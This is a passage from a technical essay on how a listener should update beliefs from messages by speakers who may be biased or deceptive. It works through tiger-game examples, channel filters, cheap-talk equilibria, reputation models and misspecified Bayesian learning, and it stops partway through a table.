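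### Cheaper remedies from sensor fusion

The same problem arises when several radar stations exchange estimates of an aircraft's position. If each station treats the others' estimates as independent, the network's estimates become overconfident. Engineers have two standard remedies, and neither requires one station to model another's internal state.

A *channel filter* keeps a running record of the information each pair of stations already shares. When a new estimate arrives, the station multiplies its own estimate by the new one and divides out the shared part. In the tiger game, this record can be a single number. After the first exchange, the agents share two growls. At step 4, the listener has four growls' worth of evidence and the speaker reports three, so the total is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the belief is 0.88. The shared record then rises to four growls, because each agent can now work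 out the other's first two. At step 5, the same calculation gives 6 + 5 − 4 = 7, and the belief is 0.94.

*Covariance intersection* is for stations that don't know how much they share. It takes a weighted average of the two estimates' information, with weights that add up to 1. For a question with two answers, this means averaging the logarithms of the odds:

log odds = w × (listener's log odds) + (1 − w) × (speaker's log odds)

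Evidence that both parties hold gets a total weight of *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1, so the listener doesn't double count it. Evidence that only one of them holds gets less than its full weight, so the listener can't add up independent evidence properly.

| What the listener does with the report at step 4 | Growls it counts | Belief in L |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as fresh evidence | 7 | 0.94 |
| Uses the CIPOMDP update | 5 | 0.88 |
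| Uses a channel filter | 5 | 0.88 |
| Ignores it | 4 | 0.84 |
| Uses covariance intersection with equal weights | 3.5 | 0.81 |

In this example, covariance intersection can't do better than ignoring the report. Its result always lies between the two estimates, so the most confident belief it can reach is the listener's own 0.84. It is more useful when the parties estimate several quantities at once. If one radar measures distance well and another measures direction well, the combined estimate can be better overall than either radar's own.

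A channel filter is accurate as long as information can travel between any two agents by only one route. Suppose the listener tells Ann about a growl, Ann tells the speaker, and the speaker includes it in a report to the listener. The listener's record for the speaker doesn't show that growl as shared, so the listener counts it again. Covariance intersection avoids this double counting whatever route the information took.

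The channel filter also assumes that the speaker believed what the listener told it. If the speaker had ignored the listener's first report, it would report a belief of 0.69, based only on the two growls it heard from the left. The filter would still subtract two shared growls and treat the report as containing nothing new, leaving the listener at 0.84. The correct belief is 0.88, because the speaker's second growl is new to the listener. A CIPOMDP listener could reach 0.88 if its models of the speaker included a distrustful one.

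Neither remedy tests whether the speaker is telling the truth. Both suit a network of sensors with one owner, but a listener that suspects a lie still needs the speaker model.

### When the speaker may be inverting its reports

Gmytrasiewicz sketches what happens when the listener suspects that the speaker isn't a friend. The listener adds a second set of speaker models with different payoffs. Such a speaker might report 0.6 after hearing a growl from the right, hoping that the listener will open the right-hand door and find the tiger. Gmytrasiewicz gives no figures for this case, so the ones below are derived from his 60% growls.

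Suppose that the listener has heard two growls from the left and thinks there is a 20% chance that the speaker inverts its reports, saying 0.6 when it believes 0.4. The speaker's first report is 0.6:

| Tiger | Speaker | Before the report | Speaker reports 0.6 | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | sincere | 0.554 | 0.6 | 0.332 | 0.64 |
| L | inverting | 0.138 | 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
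| R | sincere | 0.246 | 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| R | inverting | 0.062 | 0.6 | 0.037 | 0.07 |

The listener's belief in L is 0.74, compared with 0.77 if the speaker were known to be sincere. Suspicion of the speaker falls from 0.20 to about 0.18 because the report agrees with what the listener heard. If the listener had heard both growls from the right, the same report would have raised suspicion to 0.23. One report changes trust very little here because each growl is weak evidence.

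The speaker's next report can show whether it is sincere or inverting, because the listener has now told it something. Suppose that at step 3 both kinds of speaker receive and believe the listener's own report of 0.6. A sincere speaker that reported 0.6 had heard a growl from the left. It now believes 0.77 or 0.6, depending on its second growl, and reports what it believes. An inverting speaker that reported 0.6 had heard a growl from the right, which the listener's report cancels out. Its second growl moves its belief to 0.6 or 0.4, and it reports 0.4 or 0.6 respectively. A report of 0.77 can therefore come only from a sincere speaker and 0.4 only from an inverting one, but 0.6 could come from either.

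Therefore, only a sincere speaker can report 0.77, and only an inverting one can report 0.4. If the listener has heard a third growl from the left and the speaker reports 0.77, the listener stops suspecting the speaker and its belief in L is 0.88, the same as if it had never doubted the speaker. A listener that didn't keep track of what it had told the speaker would miss this evidence.

A more careful liar would avoid the trap by working out what an honest speaker would report if every growl had come from the opposite side. This liar could also report 0.77. If the listener starts with a 20% chance that the speaker is this kind of liar, its belief in L would reach only 0.84, and its suspicion would still be 0.14. So how well the update detects lies depends on which kinds of liar the listener's model includes.

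### The cost of the full calculation

The tiger game needs only a few multiplications per turn because Gmytrasiewicz assumes the speaker is sincere. Without that assumption, the listener has to work out from the speaker's aims how probable each message is. This requires solving the speaker's planning problem, including the speaker's predictions about the listener, for every speaker model the listener considers possible.

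Planning problems of this kind are hard even for one agent. Solving a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Over an unlimited number of steps it is *undecidable*, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly. A CIPOMDP contains POMDPs, so it is at least as hard to solve.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and approximations are possible. When future rewards are discounted, the standard method, *value iteration*, works in rounds. Each round improves the estimate of how good each belief is, multiplying the error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 100, Gmytrasiewicz's formula gives 73 rounds to come within 1 of the best possible value. But each round can take very long, because the number of possible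 future beliefs grows so quickly.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, tackle the size of the belief with an *interactive particle filter*. It extends the particle filter that the literal listener used. Here each sample consists of a state and a model of the other agent, and at higher nesting levels that model contains its own set of samples. One update has five steps:

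1. For each sample, solve the other agent's model to predict its action.
2. Draw the next state, given both agents' actions.
3. Split the sample into one copy for each observation the other agent might have made, and update the other agent's belief in each copy. At higher levels, this step runs the whole filter again on the other agent's samples.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation and of the listener's own.
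5. Draw a new set of the original size in proportion to the weights.

The paper's example of the filter uses two samples, one for each position of the tiger, and hearing that is 85% accurate. When the listener hears a growl from the left, the two samples split into four copies, with weights of 0.650 and 0.115 for the tiger being on the left, and 0.115 and 0.020 for the right. The copies for the left have 85% of the total weight, which is the exact answer. The filter doesn't handle messages, but a CIPOMDP version could also multiply each weight by the probability of the message.

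Adding a nesting level makes updates much slower. In the tiger game, one update with 1,000 samples took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2. The number of samples grows exponentially with the level, so a level-2 belief with 500 samples per level contains 250,000. The largest problem tested was a drone searching a three-by-three grid for a target that might move, with 36 states, five actions and three observations. An update with 200 samples took about 11 minutes at level 2. These times come from the computers of 2009. A current machine would be much faster, but the exponential growth would remain.

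The filter also doesn't reduce the number of possible futures. In the tiger game, an agent could hold 18 different beliefs at the second time step, 324 at the third and more than 100,000 at the fifth. Planning three steps ahead in the drone problem took 21 minutes at level 1, even with only 100 samples. Considering a random selection of possible observations reduced the growth in possible futures.

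*Point-based methods* reduce computation by planning only for a selection of beliefs the agent might reach. According to *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023), exact methods for single-agent POMDPs were practical only for problems with very few states, while point-based methods have handled hundreds or thousands. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, adapted the idea to interactive POMDPs, where exact solutions are feasible only in the simplest settings.

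Kakarlapudi applied a third approach to CIPOMDPs themselves: *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones most. He tested it on teams of two, three or four agents fighting wildfires. An agent could say, truthfully or not, that its suppressant tank was full, half-full or empty, or it could say nothing. The agents represented each belief with 100 samples and planned five steps ahead.

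Communication helped when the agents had to cooperate. In the three-agent test, the largest fire needed all three agents at once. Agents that could communicate put it out 0.72 times per run on average, compared with 0.20 for similar agents without messages. In the two-agent test, where each agent also had a small fire that it could put out alone, communication made no real difference. Communication also increased computing time. When four agents planned one after another, a run took 109 seconds with messages and 30 seconds without.

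These results are more informative about sending messages than about interpreting them. Kakarlapudi decided by hand how the simplest agents would react to each message, assuming, for example, that an agent reporting a full tank would go to the shared fire 95% of the time. The level-1 agents didn't expect any messages from the neighbours they modelled, and planning at level 2 was too slow. Belief updates could also fail. Each combination of observation and messages leads to a different belief, and the planner could not simulate every combination. If the one that occurred was missing, the agent was left with an empty belief.

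In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), agents cook together in a version of the video game Overcooked, with new orders arriving during play. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible division of the work. It starts from a prior and, on each turn, multiplies in the likelihoods of the agents' actions, their messages and its own observations under that division. A language model supplies the likelihood of the messages, which is the probability of their exact words under each division. An agent speaks when it is uncertain enough about who is doing what.

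When the agents could see the whole kitchen, dialogue helped little because they could infer each other's tasks by watching. When they could see only part of it, agents without dialogue took about 59% longer on average, or 18 more time steps, than agents with it. A language model that chose actions directly, without explicit beliefs, failed to complete the orders in any of the tests. The tests covered only two kitchen layouts, with short queues of orders and six runs of each configuration.

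Their method avoids the extra computation of nested models by making the probability of an utterance depend only on the division of work, not on what the speaker wants or has already heard. If one agent proposes a plan and the other repeats it, the formula counts both utterances in full. As written, it even counts the agent's own words as evidence for that agent's belief. Repetition can be informative here, since a cook who repeats a plan has probably accepted it. But if the cooks were discussing whether the soup was burning, the second might only be repeating what the first had said, and the formula would count the same evidence twice.

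## Deciding whether to rely on a message or check it

Once the listener has updated its belief, it has to choose between acting on that belief and spending time or effort to improve it. The guest can put on her coat straight away, or she can open the window and feel the air. Opening the window takes a few seconds, and it helps only if what she feels might change what she wears.

### The value of one more observation

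The *value of information* compares the best decision the listener could make after a check with the best decision it could make now:

value of information = Σ p(z) · V(z) − V(now)

The sum runs over the possible observations *z*, and V is the expected payoff of the best action available at that point. If the result is greater than the payoff lost by checking, the listener should check the message.

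Gmytrasiewicz doesn't work through this choice, so this example simplifies his tiger game to one agent and one decision. The agent gains 20 for opening the safe door, loses 50 for opening the tiger's, and gets 0 for walking away. It may first listen at most once more, which subtracts 1 from its payoff and gives the correct location 60% of the time. If *p* is its belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 20*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.714.

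The listener has heard two growls from the left and a report of 0.6 from the speaker. As calculated earlier, its belief is 0.771 if it knows the speaker is friendly, and 0.741 if it sees a 20% chance that the speaker inverts its reports.

| | Speaker certainly friendly | 20% chance of an inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in L | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Value of opening the right-hand door now | 4.0 | 1.9 |
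| Belief after another growl from the left | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Belief after a growl from the right | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Value of listening first, less the cost | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The trusting listener should open the door and the suspicious one should listen first, although their beliefs differ by only three percentage points. A growl from the right would lower either listener's belief below 0.714, so they would walk away. Walking away would spare the trusting listener an average loss of only 1.5, and the suspicious one 4.1. Allowing for the chance of hearing such a growl, listening is therefore worth 0.7 to the trusting listener and 1.8 to the suspicious one. Listening carries a penalty of 1, so only the suspicious listener gains from it. The decision switches at a belief of about 0.763, so a suspicion of 6% is enough to make checking worthwhile.

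If the agent could listen twice instead of once, even the trusting listener should listen first, because after a growl from the right it could listen again instead of walking away. Listening first would raise its expected value from 4.0 to 4.2.

The listener can also learn about the speaker from a check. If the suspicious listener could look behind the door and found the tiger on the left, its suspicion would fall from 0.18 to 0.14. Finding the tiger on the right would raise its suspicion to 0.27. The table includes only the payoff from the present decision, so it understates the value of checking messages from a speaker that the listener expects to hear from again.

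A CIPOMDP agent takes these later benefits into account. It values a belief *b* by

U(b) = max { R(b, a, n) + δ · Σ p(m, z | b, a) · U(b′) }

The maximum is over the actions *a* the agent could take and the messages *n* it could send. R is the expected immediate reward, including any cost of sending the message, and δ is the discount factor for future rewards. b′ is the belief the agent would hold after receiving message *m* and observation *z*. The agent therefore uses the same formula to value listening for a growl, waiting for another report, and opening a door. Gmytrasiewicz's framework does not yet cover asking the speaker questions such as "Are you sure?", which he leaves for later work.

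### How much a biased speaker can convey

The tiger example used a fixed probability of an inverted report, but the two parties may also keep adapting to each other, as the hostile speaker and its listener did earlier. In an *equilibrium*, each does the best it can given what the other does, so neither has a reason to change.

Crawford and Sobel worked out what this implies for a speaker whose aims differ slightly from the listener's. They studied *cheap talk*, which Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007) defines as communication in which neither party's payoff depends on the message itself, so the message matters only through what the listener does in response.

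Suppose a mechanic knows how worn a car's brakes are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner chooses how much to spend, measured on the same scale, and loses the square of the difference between the spending and the wear. The mechanic wants the owner to spend *b* more than the wear justifies, and loses the square of the difference between the spending and that target.

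If the owner believed every figure, the mechanic would add *b* to the true one. An owner who knew this would subtract *b*, the mechanic would then add 2*b*, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the true value.

The ranges have to leave the mechanic no reason to name the wrong one. An owner who hears a range spends its midpoint. If the wear lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the mechanic must like both messages equally, so the boundary plus *b* must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, of which the lowest has length *w*, the lengths add up to

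N·w + 2N(N − 1)·b = 1

Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so the mechanic can convey at most three. The lowest range has length 0.4/3, or 0.13, and the cuts fall at 0.13 and 0.47. The owner spends 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on which range the mechanic reports. A mechanic who finds wear of 0.13 would like him to spend 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30.

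| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Share of the owner's expected squared error that the messages remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

If the mechanic's bias is one quarter or more, nothing he says is informative, even though he and the owner both still want more spent on badly worn brakes than on barely worn ones. With a smaller bias, "barely worn" is more precise than "badly worn", because a mechanic who wants more spending is less tempted to understate the wear than to overstate it.

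These figures are upper limits. An equilibrium with fewer ranges is always possible too, including one in which the mechanic talks at random and the owner ignores him. Both parties have a reason to prefer the most informative equilibrium, because before the mechanic inspects the car, his expected loss equals the owner's plus b², so greater precision helps them equally. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but they supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

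The owner can do better if the mechanic has evidence to show. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the mechanic can photograph the brakes and can't fake the picture. If the brakes are more worn than the owner would assume without a picture, the mechanic shows him one. The owner then assumes less wear when he sees no picture, which gives the mechanic a reason to photograph slightly better brakes as well. This continues until only unworn brakes go without a picture. If the owner asks for evidence that is hard to fake, he gets the benefit of a check without inspecting the brakes.

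### Honesty at low stakes

When a speaker and listener interact repeatedly, the speaker may tell the truth now so that the listener will believe later messages. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may provide accurate information while little depends on it, then use the resulting trust to deceive the listener when the stakes are high.

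A two-message example shows when this is worthwhile. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the speaker knows which. The listener chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the stake times the squared distance from the state, so its best choice is its probability that the state is 1. The speaker is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. The listener starts with a probability of 0.8 that the speaker is a friend, and learns the true state after each message.

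An enemy has no reason to protect its reputation at the last message, so it lies. If the listener trusts it at 0.8, the lie gains the enemy 0.8², or 0.64, for each unit of stake. If the listener knows it is an enemy, the listener ignores the message and chooses 0.5, which gives the enemy 0.25. The enemy's reputation is therefore worth 0.39 times the last stake. If the listener expects even an enemy to be honest in the first message, a lie there would gain the enemy the whole first stake. An enemy will therefore tell the truth in the first message if the first stake is at most 0.39 times the last.

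| First stake as a multiple of the second | Chance that an enemy lies first time | Trust after a true first message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 or less | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.96 |
| 1.25 or more | 100% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the true message doesn't change trust, because an enemy would have sent it too. This also holds for longer records. Suppose ten messages have a stake of 1 and an eleventh has a stake of 10. An enemy gains 6.4 if it waits until the last message to lie, but 5.75 if it lies on the first (1 on that message and a quarter of the stake on each of the others). The listener should therefore still put the probability of a friend at 0.8 after ten true messages. A listener that counted true and false messages, starting from Beta(8, 2), which has the same mean, would have raised its trust to 0.90 just before the enemy's lie.

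As the stakes rise, the listener should give less weight to earlier true messages that an enemy would have gained little by falsifying. Sobel summarizes that speakers become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information.

If the listener can choose the stakes, it should increase them in steps. The listener learns nothing from a trivial test followed by a large commitment, because an enemy passes the test. In the example, some enemies reveal themselves by deceiving the listener in the first round once the first stake is more than 0.39 times the second. The listener loses less to these enemies than it would have lost in the second round.

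The listener should also check more often when the stakes are higher, because the benefit of a check grows with the stakes and the penalty for checking usually stays the same. If all the payoffs for opening a door in the tiger example were ten times as large, one more growl would be worth about 7 to the trusting listener instead of 0.7, and the penalty for listening again would still be 1.

### When an honest adviser shades the truth

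The friend in Sobel's model always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks whether an honest adviser would still do so if she had a reputation to protect. His leading example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is an ill-conceived way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker may take her for a racist and discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend the policy against her own judgement, even if she cares only that he makes good decisions.

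In Morris's model, an adviser gives advice on two successive decisions. She is right with probability greater than 1/2 but less than 1. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, and a bad one always wants him to lean in the same direction. Morris applies the model, for example, to a financial adviser who may be trying to offload surplus stock.

Suppose such an adviser is right 75% of the time, the investor thinks she is good with probability 0.5, and a bad adviser always says "buy". If a good adviser always reported honestly, the investor's trust would change as follows:

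| Advice | Trust if the asset does well | Trust if it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "Don't buy" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Advice to buy lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.43 even when it proves correct, because a bad adviser is still more likely than a good one to have given it. A good adviser who expects the asset to do well must therefore choose between helping the investor today and keeping her influence for later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she will not always be honest if the later decision matters more than about 12 times as much to her as the present one.

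Her shading makes both kinds of advice less informative. If she says "don't buy" half the time when she thinks the investor should buy, the likelihood ratio of "don't buy" falls from 3 to 1.4. The likelihood ratio of "buy" falls from 1.4 to 1.2, because a larger share of the advisers who say "buy" are bad.

Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first round of advice conveys no information. The more the good adviser wants to distinguish herself from the bad one, the more often she says "don't buy". The bad adviser then has less reason to say "buy", because she would lose more trust and the investor would hardly believe her. Eventually both advisers give the same uninformative advice.

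This complicates the lesson of Sobel's model for a listener. An enemy saving its reputation for a bigger occasion tells the truth in minor messages, although they reveal nothing about its character, whereas a good adviser who is worried about looking biased is least reliable on minor matters. The results differ because the bad speakers want different things. An enemy who wants the listener to be wrong has no favourite message, so a friend doesn't damage her reputation by telling the truth. But a good adviser may avoid the message that a biased speaker would favour. In some circumstances, though, unbiased experts deliberately take the "incorrect" stance for the sake of their reputation, as Chen and Ishida (2014) find in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*.

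Judging advisers by their advice can still be worthwhile. Concern for her reputation sometimes makes a bad adviser report honestly, and the listener may learn which kind of adviser it has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from the good adviser's shading. If the bad adviser in his model cares much more about the later decision, she does the most to build her reputation when trust in her is intermediate. When trust is very high or very low, she lies most of the time, since one more message would hardly change that trust. A listener that is almost certain of its adviser is therefore less protected by her concern for her reputation.

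Morris's result depends on the adviser being unable to prove afterwards what information she had. If she could, concern for her reputation would encourage her to tell the truth. A listener that wants candid advice can therefore ask for the evidence behind it, or consult someone whose answer won't affect whether they are trusted later.

### Checking and punishment

The threat of punishment deters Joe only if the guest is likely enough to catch him. Suppose he gains 1 from a successful prank and loses 5 if she catches him. If she checks each message with probability *c*, a prank gains him (1 − c) − 5c on average, so he should stop once she checks more than one message in six.

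Suppose the guest loses 1 by checking a message and 10 by believing a lie. If Joe never lied, she would have no reason to check, and if she never checked, he would lie every time. In equilibrium, she checks one message in six and he lies one time in ten, so her average loss is the same whether she checks or not. If his penalty rose from 5 to 9, she would check only one message in ten, but he would lie as often as before, because his rate of lying depends on her losses and not on his own.

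She does better if she can commit to a rate of checking and let Joe know it. In equilibrium, she loses 1 per message on average, whether she checks it or trusts it unchecked. If she commits to checking slightly more than one message in six, Joe stops lying and her average loss falls to about 0.17. The commitment is hard to keep, because once Joe is honest every check seems wasted.

When the speaker can make honest mistakes, the guest also has to decide which false messages to punish. If she stopped listening after one false message, an honest speaker who is right 80% of the time would last five messages on average. Morris notes that if advisers had perfect information, the listener could treat any false message as proof of a bad adviser. Even a bad adviser who cared enough about the later decision would then tell the truth.

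Withdrawing trust also works as a punishment only if the agents will interact again. Gmytrasiewicz compares the guest and Joe to players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who can cooperate because each can punish the other for defecting. But if both know which day is the last, Joe has nothing to lose by lying on that day, so he will lie. The guest won't believe him on the last day whatever he has done before, so Joe has nothing to lose by lying on the day before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

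*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can restore the value of a reputation in such finite games. For example, the enemy with eleven messages tells the truth ten times, even though it knows which message is the last, because the listener thinks it may be a friend.

### Equilibrium or finite nesting

Equilibrium models assume that the mechanic's bias, the payoffs and the probability of each level of wear are *common knowledge*, meaning that both parties know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz cites an argument that agents can't reach this state in practice. CIPOMDPs therefore stop at a finite nesting level, which guarantees that an agent can compute its prediction of the other in finite time. But they require assumptions about how a literal listener behaves and how many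 levels the speaker uses.

A literal owner spends whatever figure he hears, so a level-1 mechanic with a bias of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the true wear. A level-2 owner subtracts 0.05 and recovers the wear exactly, except near the top of the scale, where the mechanic can't add the full 0.05. A level-3 mechanic adds 0.10, and a level-4 owner subtracts it. So at low levels, an owner one level above the mechanic learns almost everything about the wear, while in equilibrium he learns only which of three ranges it is in.

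If the owner misjudges the mechanic's exaggeration by one step of 0.05, his spending is off by the same amount, which is still less than the typical error of 0.13 in equilibrium. If he misjudges it by three steps, his spending is off by 0.15, slightly worse than in equilibrium.

The two approaches can lead to the same result if the reasoning continues for long enough. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, studies what happens when the parties to a Crawford–Sobel game keep replacing their strategies with best responses to each other. He calls an equilibrium stable if this process returns to it from any nearby starting point. Under some conditions, exactly one equilibrium is stable. When the speaker's bias at the top of the scale is upward, like the mechanic's, that equilibrium has the largest possible number of ranges. This gives some reason to expect the most informative equilibrium,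 but only after enough rounds of adjustment.

Equilibrium is therefore the better guide when the parties have had time to adjust and know each other's interests well. Garages and regular customers may reach it by trial and error, because customers learn to discount exaggeration they can predict. Equilibrium is also a sensible basis for planning if the listener thinks the speaker fully understands how the listener reasons.

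At a first meeting or in an unfamiliar situation, finite nesting is usually a better guide than equilibrium analysis. Ransom and colleagues' pirates, for instance, didn't infer the explorer's suspicion from the make-up of the crew, as an equilibrium player would have. Equilibrium analysis also doesn't determine what words mean, since a mechanic and an owner who both used "badly worn" for good brakes and "barely worn" for bad ones would be in equilibrium too. A nested model starts from a literal listener, so it predicts which words the mechanic will use.

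A listener that doesn't know the speaker's level can assign probabilities to several levels, because a CIPOMDP can include models of different depths. One check may then be enough to tell them apart. If the mechanic says 0.45 and an independent inspection finds wear of 0.40, he probably expected the owner to take him literally, but if it finds 0.35, he probably expected the owner to subtract 0.05.

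## When the listener's model is wrong or the speaker reasons more deeply

Most of the listeners so far have given some probability to the kind of speaker they were facing. A *misspecified* model gives the truth zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't correct this, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Suppose the tiger stays behind the right-hand door. In each round, the listener hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time. The speaker makes a new observation, which is correct 80% of the time, and reports the opposite, so it says "L" in 80% of rounds.

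A listener that is certain the speaker is sincere multiplies its odds on L by 4 for every "L". In ten typical rounds it hears "L" eight times and "R" twice, along with six growls from the right and four from the left. Its odds on L are then 4⁶/1.5², or about 1,800 to 1, and they keep growing.

A second listener gives a 1% probability to the speaker being an inverter. Soon only two explanations remain plausible: the speaker is sincere and the tiger is on the left, or the speaker is an inverter and the tiger is on the right. Both predict the message "L" in 80% of rounds, so the listener can't use messages to tell them apart, however many it receives. It can only use the growls, which are weak evidence.

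| Typical rounds | Belief in L if certain of sincerity | Belief in L with a 1% prior for inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The inverting explanation starts out 99 times less probable than the sincere one. Ten typical rounds include two more growls from the right than from the left, which multiplies the odds of the inverting explanation by only 1.5², or 2.25. The two explanations therefore become equally probable after about 57 rounds on average. Some listeners take much longer by chance, and about 2% would still favour L after 200 rounds.

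Whether the prior is zero matters much more than its size. With a 10% prior for inversion, the explanations become equally probable after about 27 rounds, and with a 0.1% prior, after about 85. The accuracy of the listener's own sensor matters more than the size of the prior. If the growls were 85% accurate, a listener with a 1% prior would need only about four rounds. But if the tiger moved to a random door each round, the same listener would need about 159 rounds with the original sensor, because each growl would then be evidence about only one message.

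### Where a wrong model settles

The statistician Robert Berk studied the general case in 1966. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises his result that a listener that gives the truth zero probability ends up believing in a limited set of hypotheses, but its belief may never settle within that set.

The surviving hypotheses are those closest to the truth. Distance is usually measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, and averages it over the observations that actually occur. The listener that is certain the speaker is sincere has only two hypotheses. The hypothesis that the tiger is on the left predicts the messages correctly but the growls wrongly, so its distance from the truth is 0.2 × ln 1.5,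 or 0.08 per round. The hypothesis that the tiger is on the right predicts the growls correctly but the messages wrongly, so its distance is 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83 per round. The listener settles on the left because that hypothesis is about ten times closer, even though the tiger is on the right.

Beliefs don't settle when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the inverter's observations were only 60% accurate, each of the listener's two hypotheses would be wrong about one stream of evidence and right about the other. The listener's odds would then drift at random. After 100 rounds, it would have about a 60% chance of being more than 95% sure of one answer, with either answer equally likely. Given enough time, it would repeatedly switch from being confident of one answer to being confident of the other.

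### Small doubts about what messages mean

An obvious remedy is to give every possibility some probability, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that listeners who see the same evidence can still fail to agree if they are even slightly unsure how it relates to the state. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian statistics, expected that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability at the start would eventually learn it from informative evidence, so two people who see the same evidence should end up agreeing.

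In the standard model, each listener is certain how often the messages are right. Suppose a listener is certain that a speaker is right 75% of the time, and hears "L" in 60% of 10,000 messages. That frequency is practically impossible in either state, but it is far less probable if the state is R, so the listener becomes sure that the state is L. However long the record grows, it attributes the mismatch to chance and still expects 75% of future messages to be "L".

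Acemoglu and colleagues object to this refusal to question the model, and instead treat every frequency as possible. In their main example, each listener is nearly certain that the speaker's accuracy lies in a narrow range. But it leaves a small probability that the accuracy is anywhere from 0 to 1, in which case it learns nothing about the state from the messages.

Suppose Ann expects an accuracy within half a percentage point of 75%, and Bob expects one within half a point of 77%. Each gives a 1% probability to the alternative. Ann initially gives L a probability of two thirds, and Bob gives it one third. They hear the same messages, exactly three quarters of which say "L".

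| Messages heard | Ann's belief in L | Bob's belief in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 5,000 | above 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | above 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 20,000 | above 0.99 | 0.33 |

At first Bob can't tell 75% from 77%, so he takes the messages as coming from the speaker he expected. With thousands of messages he can, and he concludes that this is a different speaker whose messages he doesn't know how to interpret, so he should return to his prior. Before hearing anything, each of them could have predicted with about 99% confidence that they would learn the state and the other would not.

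More messages of the same kind could weaken Bob's belief. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

The general theorem is that for every standard model, some vanishingly small amount of doubt makes both listeners nearly certain of lasting disagreement, but not every kind of small doubt has this effect. If the likelihood ratios change smoothly, the outcome depends on how fast a listener's probability falls as the speaker's accuracy moves away from the expected value. With a normal distribution, which falls very fast, the listeners still end up agreeing. With a distribution that falls only as a power of the distance, such as the Pareto distribution,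 some disagreement remains.

That disagreement may be small. For one such distribution (with an exponent of 2) and two listeners who start at even odds, the paper's formula gives a gap of 10 percentage points if one expects 70% accuracy and the other 90%. If they expect 75% and 77%, like Ann and Bob, the gap is less than 0.2 points. The large gap in the table depends on the abrupt edges of Ann and Bob's ranges as well as their different priors.

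Other results still hold when doubts are small. Each listener can still be nearly certain of learning the state. The two will agree closely for a long stretch in the middle of the record, as Ann and Bob do between 100 and 5,000 messages. The smaller their doubts, the longer that stretch can be. If they consider every frequency possible, they also come to agree about what the speaker will say next, and more messages can't resolve their only remaining disagreement, which is about what the speaker's messages mean.

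### When the listener's own observations are biased

The listener that eventually detected the inverter relied on growls that were noisy but not biased toward either door. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) examines what happens when the listener doesn't know that its own observations are biased.

In their model, an agent faces a new question every period, such as how well masks prevent disease or how much fraud there was in an election. It never learns the true answers, but it has its own reasoning or direct experience, and it hears reports from sources whose reliability it doesn't know. Each question has a conservative position, which in the main case is unrelated to the truth. The *accuracy* of a source is the correlation of its reports with the truth, and its *bias* is their correlation with the conservative position. The agent's own reasoning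 has an accuracy and a bias too, but the agent is certain that this bias is zero.

The agent judges each source by how closely the source's reports match its own reasoning. If it knows the accuracy of its own reasoning, its trust in a source, meaning its estimate of the source's accuracy, approaches

source's accuracy + (agent's bias × source's bias) / agent's accuracy

Suppose the agent's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1:

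| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Agent's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
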